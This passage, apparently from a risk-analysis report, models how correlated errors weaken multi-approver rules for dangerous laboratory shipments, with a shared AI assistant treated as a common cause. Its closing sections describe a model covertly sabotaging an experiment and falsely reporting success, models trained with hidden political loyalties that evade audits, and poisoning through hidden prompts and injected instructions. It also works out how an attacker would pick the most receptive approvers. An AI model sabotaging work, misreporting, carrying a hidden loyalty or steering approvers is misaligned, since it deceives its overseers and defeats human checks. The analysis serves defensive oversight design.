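The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if one method tends to succeed where the other fails, and the pair then does better than two independent programs would.

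The earlier two officers, who each checked flawlessly for a different defect, are an extreme case of negative covariance. Specialists who sometimes make mistakes can also produce it. Suppose an officer trained in document fraud approves 2% of the requests with false licences and 18% of those with unsafe packaging, an officer trained in packaging does the reverse, and the two defects are equally common. Each officer approves 10% of the defective requests, but only 0.36% get both approvals. With two document experts, 1.64% would get both approvals, and with two independent officers who had the same overall error rate, 1% would. Choosing officers with different strengths can therefore protect the laboratory better than keeping similar officers apart.

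### How engineers model a second checker

Operators also check one another's work, so safety analysts needed to estimate how often the second person misses an error the first one made. The most widely used approach comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) describes complete independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual". Complete dependence is also unusual, though less so. Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities.

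THERP assigns each pair of people or tasks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula that uses N, the second person's normal probability of error, to calculate the probability that the second person errs when the first already has. The table applies the formulas to officers with N = 0.1.

| Dependence | Formula | Second errs if first did | Both err | All three err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
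| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.0021 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0229 | 0.0052 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Even low dependence doubles the risk that all three officers approve a harmful request, and high dependence multiplies it by 30.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. A firm that prepares the return can't detect a believable but false record of expenses, so it depends completely on what its customer supplies. If the customer and the firm each do the arithmetic separately, their arithmetic mistakes are independent. Someone who checks a column of figures by adding it again from top to bottom has high dependence on the first attempt, and adding from bottom to top lowers it. The scientific director sees only the assistant's briefing, and so depends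 on it as completely as the firm depends on the customer's expense records.

The last column of the table uses the handbook's simplifying assumption that only the immediately preceding task or person matters. This assumption works badly when officers share an adviser. In the earlier example with a follow rate of 0.8, an officer approves 17% of harmful requests. If one officer has approved a harmful request, the probability that a second will also approve it is 43%. If two have approved it, the probability for the third is 71%, because two wrongful approvals make it likely that the assistant gave bad advice. An analyst who used 43% for both the second and the third officer would estimate the risk that all three approve at 3.1% instead of 5.2%.

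Specialists disagree about how often to assume dependence. SPAR-H is a later method adapted from THERP. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that THERP's assumptions suit small steps such as turning switches. For larger tasks, they consider independence more likely and think analysts should need a compelling reason to assume dependence. In their view, the main reason is a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. An operator who has misdiagnosed the problem is more likely to make another error, but one who understands the plant and presses the wrong button is not.

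Whaley and Kelly add that different crews and long intervals don't guarantee independence, because people can share a mindset. New information from any source can break the dependence if it changes how the operators understand the situation, but not if they explain it away. Whaley and Kelly presented much of this as new guidance that still needed evaluation, but it fits the laboratory well. If an assistant gives three officers the same wrong account of an institute, their decisions meet even the stricter condition for dependence. A telephone call to the real institute could provide the kind of information that ends it.

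In 2021 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, published a newer but similar model for assessing how the failure of a first action changes the context in which people carry out later ones.

### Testing the THERP formulas

The percentages behind THERP's levels came from judgement. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park combine the five formulas into one:

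P(second error, given the first) = a + (1 − a) × N

The degree of dependence, a, is 5% at the low level, 14.3% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. When both people have the same error rate, a is also the correlation between their errors.

Yang and Park estimated a from records of student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor. For one pair of steps, four of twelve students failed the first step, and one of those four also failed the second. With an assumed normal error rate of 0.001, the estimated dependence is about 25%. Across eight pairs of steps, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

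This is weak evidence for replacing the old values. Both estimates of 100% come from steps that only one or two students failed. Every pair in the published table had at least one student who failed both steps, so if Yang and Park left out pairs with no joint failures, the estimates are too high. The same student also performed both steps, so the data are about how one person's errors follow each other. A second person might well have noticed the first mistake. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and do not yet offer new values.

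They also found more dependence between two steps when the steps involved different kinds of mental activity. This may be because operators often diagnose a situation and then act on the diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong action. That explanation would fit Whaley and Kelly's emphasis on the operator's understanding.

### What happens when people check each other

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, and the nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call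 priming.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double checks the hospital required and fewer errors. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may have been more attentive when the check was their own idea, but an observational study can't establish that. The study also can't show how well independent checks work, because there were so few of them. It does show how easily a rule that requires two people can lead to one person reaching a conclusion and the other agreeing with it. An officer who reads an assistant's recommendation before opening the file is primed in the same way as the nurse.

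A second checker can also make the first one less careful. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked participants to supervise an automated system in a simulation, either alone or with another person who had the same duty. Those who shared the duty checked the system less. Psychologists call this social loafing, when people put in less effort because others are responsible for the same result.

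Social loafing can make a joint error more likely even if the officers' errors remain independent. If each of three officers relaxes because the other two are checking, and their individual error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the chance that all three err rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. Loafing calls for more effort and a shared adviser calls for separate information, because neither remedy would solve both problems.

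### When three people are all wrong

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measures how often people's errors coincide in three large sets of human judgements. In the first, 2,571 people labelled 10,000 images. In the second, 2,442 people identified the emotion an actor was portraying in 7,442 clips. The third contained 6,608 forecasters' answers to 497 questions about future events.

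Beaumaster and Schrater compared how often three people all got the same item wrong with the rate expected from their accuracy if their errors were independent. All three were wrong 39 times as often as expected on the images, and 2.7 times as often on both the emotions and the forecasts. Eckhardt and Lee's theory may explain why the ratio for images is so large. If most images are easy but a few are misleading, people will rarely be wrong, and their errors will usually be on the same few images.

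Choosing more accurate forecasters helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Among the most accurate tenth, three forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Similarly, if the laboratory hires more accurate officers, their individual records may improve much more than the rule's protection does.

The forecasting data also allow a comparison between sharing a method and sharing information. The organisers assigned training to forecasters at random. After adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster accuracy, Beaumaster and Schrater found that forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Pairs from the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. For groups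 of three, the ratio was 1.21.

That increase is small compared with the effect of difficult questions. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so similar people may have ended up together. Beaumaster and Schrater also chose this analysis after seeing the data. Still, the result supports the idea that approvers should worry more about a shared source of information than about a shared professional background. Officers who all consult one assistant might show a larger effect than these forecasters did, because the forecasters could see their teammates disagree.

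### From valves to persuaded approvers

Much of the engineers' approach applies to approvers. The laboratory can list what its officers have in common, ask which of these could mislead them all, and separate the root cause of an error from the coupling that lets it affect several officers. The software experiment and the human data both show that people who work apart can still fail together, so the laboratory should expect some dependence among its officers' errors even if it bans AI.

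The numbers for components don't carry over easily to officers, because people reason. Officers can notice that an argument is weak or telephone the receiving institute, which could make them less vulnerable to a shared cause than machinery is. But they can also relax because someone else is checking, or mistake a colleague's failure for confirmation that all is well. And someone who controls the advice can wait for the request that matters, whereas a physical cause such as humidity acts regardless of what is at stake.

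Approvers' susceptibility to the assistant's errors can also change over time. An officer who has caught the assistant in an error may distrust it for months, and one who has found it reliable may stop checking. A follow rate measured in one month may therefore be wrong by the next, whereas the binomial model assumes that every component has the same fixed chance of failing in a shock.

The greatest practical difference is in the data. Engineers could estimate beta factors because operators had reported thousands of failures, and because a pump that fails to start is usually easy to recognise. No comparable register records wrongful approvals and the advice each approver received. Many wrongful approvals may never be discovered, since a dangerous shipment can arrive without incident. If the laboratory borrowed the average beta factor of 0.1 from pumps and valves, it would therefore have a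 precise-looking number but no evidence that it applies to approvals.

The laboratory could collect some evidence by giving its officers invented harmful requests along with false advice, and counting how often they approve the same ones. If the joint error rate were near 1%, 300 such tests would produce only about three joint failures. A new version of the assistant might make different mistakes, and the laboratory would then have to repeat the tests.

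## How fast added approvers lose their value

Suppose the laboratory raises its rule from 3-of-3 to 5-of-5. If each officer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests and they err independently, the two extra signatures cut the chance of approving a harmful request from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. If their errors have a shared cause, the same two signatures might cut that chance ninefold, by a third or by almost nothing. The result depends on how often the officers err together and on how the shared cause works.

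As before, a rule needs k consents from n approvers, and each approver wrongly approves a harmful request with probability p.

### The effective number of approvers

Score an officer 1 for approving a harmful request and 0 for refusing it. For two officers with the same p, the pairwise correlation r between their errors is

r = (P(both approve) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The correlation r between two officers' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each officer approves 10% of harmful requests (p = 0.1) and 1.9% of harmful requests get both approvals, r is (0.019 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.1.

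Now average the scores of all n officers on each request, which gives the share of them who erred. This share varies from request to request, and its variance is

p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For m independent officers the variance would be p × (1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of approvers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.1, three officers are worth 2.5 independent ones, five are worth 3.6, ten are worth 5.3, and a thousand are worth 9.9. The effective number stays below 1/r, which is 10 here, however many officers the laboratory adds.

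The formula comes from survey sampling. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook used it to correct for similar answers from people in the same cluster. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for decision-makers who combine several estimates. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low".

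Precision is the right measure for someone who averages forecasts, but it is a poor guide to how often at least k officers err on the same request, which is what matters under a k-of-n rule. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how groups solve problems reliably, applies the formula only to how sharply the vote share concentrates. Two groups with the same variance can still differ greatly in how often everybody is wrong.

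*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides data for checking the formula. Nine AI models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The average judge was wrong on 32.5% of the pairs. With that error rate, about 2.18 independent judges would all be wrong on 8.6% of pairs, and nine would all be wrong on 0.004%. The nine models were in fact all wrong on 5.1%. The estimate based on 2.18 judges was much closer than the one based on nine, but it overstated the risk by more than half. In other cases, the formula leads to an understatement of the risk.

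The effective number also depends on the measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) calculated it in three ways for 32 AI judges on three language tasks. The panel was worth about two votes when they counted right and wrong answers. It was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human judgements when they measured how closely the panel's mix of answers matched the human mix, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured the diversity of its errors.

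### A ceiling on the value of unanimity

For a rule that requires everyone's consent, the beta factor gives a more direct answer. Extended from three officers to n, the earlier calculation with Fleming's model puts the probability that all of them approve a harmful request at roughly

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because it ignores the small overlap between shared and separate errors. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it gives the figures below. The gain is the single officer's risk divided by the group's.

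| Approvers, all of whom must consent | Harmful request goes through | Gain over one approver | Gain if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0181 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.0107 | 9.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 10.0 | 10,000 |

The second officer is worth a good deal, the third adds something, and the fourth and fifth together reduce the risk by only 7%.

The gain is always less than 1/β, because it equals p divided by the group's risk, and that risk is always greater than β × p. A beta factor of 0.1 keeps the gain below 10, and a beta factor of 0.5 keeps it below 2.

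The ceiling doesn't depend on p. If the laboratory trains its officers until each wrongly approves only 1% of harmful requests, and β stays at 0.1, two officers give a gain of 9.3 and three give 9.99. Three independent officers of that quality would give 10,000. Better officers lower the laboratory's risk, but the gain approaches its ceiling with fewer of them, so further signatures add less.

This ceiling follows from the assumption that a shared cause affects everyone. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick found that the model was in some cases only slightly pessimistic for groups of up to three or four components, but generally overestimated the risk for larger ones. Some engineers therefore adjust the model. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen's slides for a Norwegian engineering course, describes a method that multiplies the shared term by 0.5 when three components must all fail,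 by 0.3 for four, by 0.2 for five and by 0.15 for six. For five officers with p and β both 0.1, the shared term would fall from 0.01 to 0.002. These multipliers rest on expert judgement about industrial safety equipment, and nobody has estimated them for people who approve requests. One assumption behind them is that a cause that has disabled two components has an even chance of disabling a third.

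### Equal correlations, unequal risks

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the pairwise correlation r between the officers' errors is (0.0181 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.09. In a real group of two officers, the risk can be calculated from p and a measured r, because together they determine how often both err, but they are not enough to calculate it for three or more.

The beta-binomial model shows why. In this model no single event misleads everyone. Instead, each harmful request has its own degree of deceptiveness, a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a smooth curve called a beta distribution. Each officer wrongly approves the request with that probability, independently of the others. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, trace the model to studies of how many animals in a litter a toxic compound affects. They also derive the probability that one more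 member errs when i members have already erred:

(p × (1 − r) + i × r) / (1 + (i − 1) × r)

Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole group errs. The table compares this model with the common-shock model, in which a shared cause affects everyone or no one, using p = 0.1 and r = 0.09 for both.

| Approvers | All err, common shock | Last errs if the rest did | All err, beta-binomial | Last errs if the rest did |
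|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0181 | 18% | 0.0181 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.0107 | 59% | 0.0045 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.0101 | 94% | 0.0014 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 99% | 0.0005 | 36% |

The two models give exactly the same risk for any pair of officers, but their risks differ by a factor of 20 with five officers and would differ by a factor of about 1,000 with ten.

In the common-shock model, a small set of requests deceives every officer, and the rest deceive each officer independently. If three officers have all approved a harmful request, it almost certainly belongs to the first set, so a fourth would almost certainly approve it too. In the beta-binomial model, three wrongful approvals suggest that the request is fairly deceptive, but it probably wouldn't deceive everybody. Fewer than one harmful request in 500 would deceive more than half of a large group, so the next officer still has a good chance of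 stopping it.

*More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, states the general point that reconstructing the full pattern of votes requires the correlations among every group of three, four and more voters, as well as those between pairs. A laboratory that had measured only the correlations between pairs of officers could not tell which of the two columns described them.

The effective number also fails to distinguish the two models. With r = 0.09, it equates five officers to 3.7 independent ones under either model. An alternative measure is the number of independent officers who would let through the same share of harmful requests under a unanimity rule. By that measure, the five officers are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones in the beta-binomial model and only 2.0 in the common-shock model. For a very large group, the averaging formula gives an effective number of 11,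 but in the common-shock model the group's unanimous approval is still equivalent to that of only two independent officers.

### When the shared cause is an adviser

As in the binomial failure rate model, bad advice from an AI assistant is a shock that each officer may resist. Three quantities describe the situation:

- e is the probability that the assistant favours a harmful request.
- f is the follow rate.
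- p₀ is the probability that an officer approves a harmful request that the assistant doesn't favour.

If the officers decide separately once they have the advice, the probability that all n approve a harmful request is

e × fⁿ + (1 − e) × p₀ⁿ

The earlier example with a follow rate of 0.8 used this formula with e and p₀ both at 0.1. Now suppose the laboratory has a much better assistant, which favours only 2% of harmful requests, and careful officers who approve only 1% of the harmful requests it doesn't favour. The follow rate is still 0.8. A single officer wrongly approves

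0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0258

of harmful requests. Three officers who must all consent let through

0.02 × 0.8³ + 0.98 × 0.01³ = 0.0102

The two extra signatures have made the laboratory 2.5 times safer. If three officers with the same individual record erred independently, they would let through a fraction of 0.0258³, or about 0.000017, and the extra signatures would make the laboratory about 1,500 times safer.

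The next table shows how many harmful requests in 100,000 go through under a unanimity rule, for different numbers of officers and different follow rates.

| Follow rate | 1 officer | 2 officers | 3 officers | 5 officers | 10 officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,980 | 510 | 250 | 63 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2,580 | 1,290 | 1,024 | 655 | 215 |
| 0.95 | 2,880 | 1,815 | 1,715 | 1,548 | 1,197 |
| 1 | 2,980 | 2,010 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

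At a follow rate of 0.8, the second officer halves the risk, mainly by catching errors the first made that didn't come from the assistant's advice. Two officers rarely make such errors on the same request, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from bad advice. Each further officer rejects that advice one time in five, which multiplies the remaining risk by about 0.8. In general, the multiplier is close to the follow rate, f. If officers always follow the assistant, those after the second remove almost no risk.

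At this rate, the laboratory would need 32 officers to be as safe as it would be with three independent ones. If each of the 32 refused 2% of sound requests for reasons of their own, together they would block nearly half of those requests.

In this formula, halving e halves the risk, while halving the follow rate f from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the risk to an eighth under a 3-of-3 rule, because f is cubed. Making officers more careful when the assistant gives good advice has almost no effect on the risk, which would stay at 0.0102 even if p₀ fell from 1% to zero. Training built around cases the assistant gets right could therefore improve every officer's record without strengthening the rule.

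Voting theorists have a similar model, in which an "opinion leader" influences voters but does not vote. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, traces it to a 1989 paper by Boland, Proschan and Tong and converts the leader's influence into a correlation. In the notation used here,

r = (f − p₀)² × e × (1 − e) / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the single officer's overall error rate, 0.0258. This gives r = 0.49. The averaging formula would then value three officers at 1.5 independent ones and any larger group at no more than 2.1. Measured by what gets past a unanimity rule, three officers are worth only 1.25, and each further officer adds about 0.06. The averaging formula is too generous to the group of three and too harsh on a group of 32, which matches three independent officers.

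The model assumes that officers err independently when the assistant doesn't favour a harmful request. Their errors are probably correlated, because some requests are harder to judge than others. But these errors are rare here, and even if they always coincided, the risk for three officers would rise only from 0.0102 to 0.0200.

It also assumes one follow rate for all bad advice. Suppose that half of the assistant's bad answers are so convincing that everyone follows them, and officers follow the other half 60% of the time. The average follow rate is still 0.8, and the risk with three officers rises only a little, to 0.0122. With ten officers it is 0.0101, almost five times the figure in the table. As more officers are added, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the convincing answers, which keep the total from ever falling below 0.01.

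### Rules that need fewer than all the approvers

Under a k-of-n rule with k below n, a request can pass despite some refusals, so bad advice doesn't have to persuade every approver. The risk is e times the binomial probability of at least k approvals calculated with f, plus 1 − e times the same probability calculated with p₀.

To model sound requests the same way, suppose the assistant opposes 10% of them, and each officer refuses with probability 0.8 when the assistant opposes the request and 0.02 when it doesn't. Each officer then refuses 9.8% of sound requests. The table compares officers who share the assistant with independent officers who have the same individual error rates.

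| Rule | Harmful approved, shared | Harmful approved, independent | Sound refused, shared | Sound refused, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 2.58% | 2.58% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 1-of-3 | 4.89% | 7.54% | 5.1% | 0.09% |
| 2-of-3 | 1.82% | 0.20% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 1.02% | 0.002% | 15.2% | 26.6% |
| 3-of-5 | 1.89% | 0.02% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

The 3-of-5 rule loses the most value when the officers share an assistant. With independent officers, it is about 156 times as good as one officer at stopping harmful requests, and it refuses far fewer sound ones. With the shared assistant, it is only 1.4 times as good at stopping harmful requests and hardly better at passing sound ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that in a standard model of correlated votes, a committee of fixed size behaves like a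 single member as the correlation approaches 1, whatever the threshold k.

Adding members to a majority rule can make it worse. The 2-of-3 rule lets through 1.82% of harmful requests, the 3-of-5 rule 1.89%, and a 6-of-11 rule would let through 1.98%. When the assistant favours a request, about 80% of a large group will approve it, so a larger group reaches a majority more reliably and the risk rises toward e, which is 2%. If the follow rate were below one half, a large group would usually fall short of a majority, and the risk would fall toward zero as members were added. *Odds Law* gives the general result that majority voting still converges on the truth if shared influences never push the members' accuracy below one half.

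That condition fails in Li and Hai's model, where the shared influence varies continuously in strength and is sometimes strong enough to mislead most of the group. Each member has an underlying score, which a cut-off turns into a vote. If each member is right 80% of the time and the correlation between any two members' scores is 0.5, the majority vote of an infinitely large group is still wrong in about 12% of cases.

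### The effect on sound requests

Under a unanimity rule, sharing an assistant has the opposite effect on wrongful refusals, making them less common. Three independent officers would refuse 26.6% of sound requests, because any one of them can block a request and they wrongly refuse different ones. When they share an assistant, they tend to refuse the same requests, and the figure drops to 15.2%.

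The laboratory would notice this improvement because applicants would complain less and officers would disagree less often. It would probably not notice that harmful requests were getting through about 600 times as often as they would with independent officers.

Raising k reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Li and Hai weigh the two errors by how common harmful requests are and how bad each error is. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and the laboratory is choosing between 2-of-3 and 3-of-3. If the officers were independent, requiring the third consent would be worthwhile only if a wrongful approval were at least 12,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With the shared assistant, that ratio falls to about 760.

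When officers judge independently, a 2-of-3 rule already works very well, so requiring the third consent prevents few wrongful approvals and blocks many sound requests. When they share an assistant, requiring it prevents about four times as many wrongful approvals as it does with independent officers, and blocks about a quarter as many additional sound requests. A shared adviser therefore makes unanimity much less safe than it appears, but can also strengthen the case for choosing it over a majority.

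Li and Hai tested this kind of adjustment on committees of AI models, using 174,384 votes from 28 models. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the test items and chose k for the other half. Choosing k based on the loss from each type of error, while assuming independent errors, reduced total loss by about 13% compared with always using a majority. Including the correlations increased the reduction to about 16% and changed the choice of k in 41% of cases. Human officers might respond differently, since these votes came from models that judged each item without seeing one another's answers.

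### When correlation lowers the risk

Correlated errors can make wrongful approval less likely. If one consent is enough, as under the 1-of-3 rule in the table, a harmful request goes through whenever any approver errs. Correlation concentrates the errors on fewer requests, so fewer harmful ones get through. Li and Hai prove that correlation always has this effect when only one consent is required (k = 1), and always has the opposite effect when every approver must consent (k = n).

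For rules in between, their results imply a simple condition. A small amount of correlation raises the risk of wrongful approval if

p < (k − 1) / (n − 1)

and lowers it if p is greater. For a 3-of-5 rule the dividing line is 0.5, and for a 2-of-10 rule it is 0.11. Suppose each officer wrongly approves 20% of harmful requests under a 2-of-10 rule. If they err independently, at least two of the ten will approve 62% of harmful requests. If they always err together, the figure is 20%.

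Correlation helps in that case only because the rule is so weak that ordinary, independent errors are enough to defeat it. One officer deciding alone would do as well as ten who always err together. Rules for dangerous actions normally require a large share of the approvers to consent, and competent approvers have a low p, so correlation nearly always makes these rules less effective.

A shared assistant can also lower the risk by making each officer more accurate, as in the earlier example based on Estlund's argument. The formula shows how accurate the assistant has to be. Suppose that without it, each officer independently approves 10% of harmful requests, and that with it, the follow rate is 0.8 and p₀ is 1%. For one officer working alone, the assistant reduces the risk if it favours fewer than 11% of harmful requests. For three officers who must all consent, it must favour fewer than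 0.2%, or about one in 500, and for five, fewer than one in 33,000.

These thresholds assume that officers without the assistant are perfectly independent, which real officers are not. In the earlier example where a tenth of harmful requests were hard to recognise, three officers without any AI let through 1.7% of harmful requests. An assistant that recommends approving up to about 3% of harmful requests would still improve on that result. Whether an assistant has weakened a rule therefore depends partly on how often the officers would have made the same mistakes without it, which few organisations are likely to have measured before introducing one.

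## When the shared influence is deliberate

When an assistant favours 2% of harmful requests by accident, its errors are unrelated to what anyone wants. For example, it might confuse two institutes with similar names. The risk is different if someone who wants a particular vial to leave the laboratory can influence what the assistant tells the officers, or if the assistant itself steers them towards approval.

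### Four sources of bad advice

An assistant may favour a harmful request because it made a mistake, because someone who trained it gave it a bias or a hidden loyalty, because an outsider tampered with it, or because it developed an aim of its own. The strength of the evidence for these causes varies a great deal.

Assistants make honest errors, some of them serious. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. The reviewers warn that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm. Developers may leave such errors out when they estimate the risk from misaligned models. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report from August 2026, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic does not count honest mistakes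 as misalignment. A low estimate of misalignment risk therefore does not show how often an assistant will misread a licence.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen 2.5, to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act in about 70% of test conversations. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user did not hold such views or when a different politician would have benefited.

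Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by prompting the models. Five standard techniques found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best technique worked in only 17% of attempts. Inspecting the training data was more effective, but a laboratory that only subscribes to an assistant can't do that. The models were fairly small, and the experiment concerned political violence, not approvals. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had seen no successful case of an adversary planting such behaviour to influence a government, and thought success unlikely. It could not rule the risk out, partly because it can see little of how governments use its models.

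Outsiders already try to tamper with assistants. Microsoft (2026) found companies publishing links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt can plant an instruction in the assistant's memory that biases its later recommendations. Search Engine Journal's *‘Summarize With AI’ Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations* reports that Microsoft counted more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies. Microsoft found that the prompts varied in effectiveness. They were meant to influence which sources assistants recommend, so they are evidence that people use the method, but not that anyone has used it against approvers.

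An outsider who wanted to reach three officers with separate assistants this way would have to get each of them to click. Hiding an instruction in the shipment application would be easier, because every officer who pastes the file into an assistant would paste in the instruction too. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's information security agency, includes such hidden instructions among the ways to attack systems in which people oversee AI. The study argues that debate has focused on whether human oversight works and neglected its security.

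An AI system has an aim of its own, as the term is used here, if it steers towards an outcome that neither its developers nor its users intended. It makes no difference to the officers whether the system wants anything in the way a person does. Evidence of such aims comes mainly from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models chose harmful actions such as blackmail in contrived tests that closed off the ethical options.

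In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario in which a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key file with zeros and reported a routine success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

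In April 2026 Anthropic stated that it did not believe its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, had dangerous coherent goals. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The idea that a deployed assistant would steer a group of real approvers towards its own goal is still inferred from these simulations, and researchers have not observed it happening.

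### Why an accident rate is the wrong input

In the formula for officers who share an assistant, e is the probability that the assistant favours a harmful request. An average over past requests is a sensible estimate of e if the assistant's errors don't depend on who would benefit from them.

Someone who controls the advice can let the assistant answer correctly for years and interfere with a single request. The assistant's record would then suggest that e is close to 0, but during the attempt it is close to 1. Call this person the attacker, a term that can also cover an AI system acting on its own aim. With a follow rate of 0.8, the probability that all three officers approve is

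0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The 3-of-3 rule therefore fails about half the time when someone attacks it, compared with about 1% of the time when a harmful request arrives in the ordinary way.

To estimate the total risk, the laboratory would need to know both how often deliberate attempts happen and how often they succeed. Suppose it receives 100 requests a year, one of them harmful, and has about a 1% chance each year of wrongly releasing a vial by accident. One deliberate attempt every 50 years would add roughly another 1%. The laboratory can't estimate how often attempts happen from its own records, which may contain no attempts, or a successful one that nobody noticed.

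An average rate of bad advice can be misleading. Lamerton and Roger's models gave bad advice about 70% of the time under the right conditions, but a test that never created those conditions would have put the rate near zero. Even a loyalty that unreliable would be dangerous. If it activated independently in each officer's conversation, each officer would approve the attacker's request about 56% of the time, and all three would approve it about 18% of the time.

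The follow rate may also be higher than usual during an attack, because an attacker can wait for a request that is hard to check or for a week when the officers are overworked. Ditz and colleagues recommend threat modelling, in which analysts examine a system from a malicious actor's point of view. For the laboratory, this means asking which request an attacker would choose and how the officers would handle it, rather than how they handle requests on average.

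### Extra approvers can help the attacker

A 3-of-5 rule lets the laboratory keep working when one officer is ill or wrongly refuses. It also lets an attack succeed when two officers refuse. The table shows how often an attack succeeds if the assistant favours the request in every officer's conversation and each officer decides separately whether to follow its advice.

| Rule | Follow rate 0.2 | Follow rate 0.5 | Follow rate 0.8 |
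|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 51% |
| 3-of-4 | 2.7% | 31% | 82% |
| 3-of-5 | 5.8% | 50% | 94% |
| 3-of-7 | 15% | 77% | 99.5% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.03% | 3.1% | 33% |

At a follow rate of 0.8, naming two more officers without requiring more consents raises the attacker's chance of success from 51% to 94%, because stopping the shipment takes three sceptical officers under the 3-of-5 rule instead of one under the 3-of-3 rule. Requiring all five officers to consent would reduce the attacker's chance to 33%, but would also cause more wrongful refusals.

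The attacker may not need to approach everyone. Suppose the five officers' follow rates are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, which average 0.8. Targeting only the three most receptive officers succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 51% for three average officers. Targeting all five raises this to 95%, but adds two conversations in which someone might become suspicious.

### What an adviser can do that humidity can't

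Humidity affects every gas detector in a room through the same physical process, but an assistant can give each officer a different reason to approve, such as a valid licence for one and a clean inspection record for another. An officer who would reject one of these arguments might accept another, so separating the officers' duties gives less protection than it would against a single false document.

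An assistant can also influence an officer long before the request arrives, as it did with the biosafety officer. An attacker with access to his months of conversations with it could learn which arguments he finds hard to resist.

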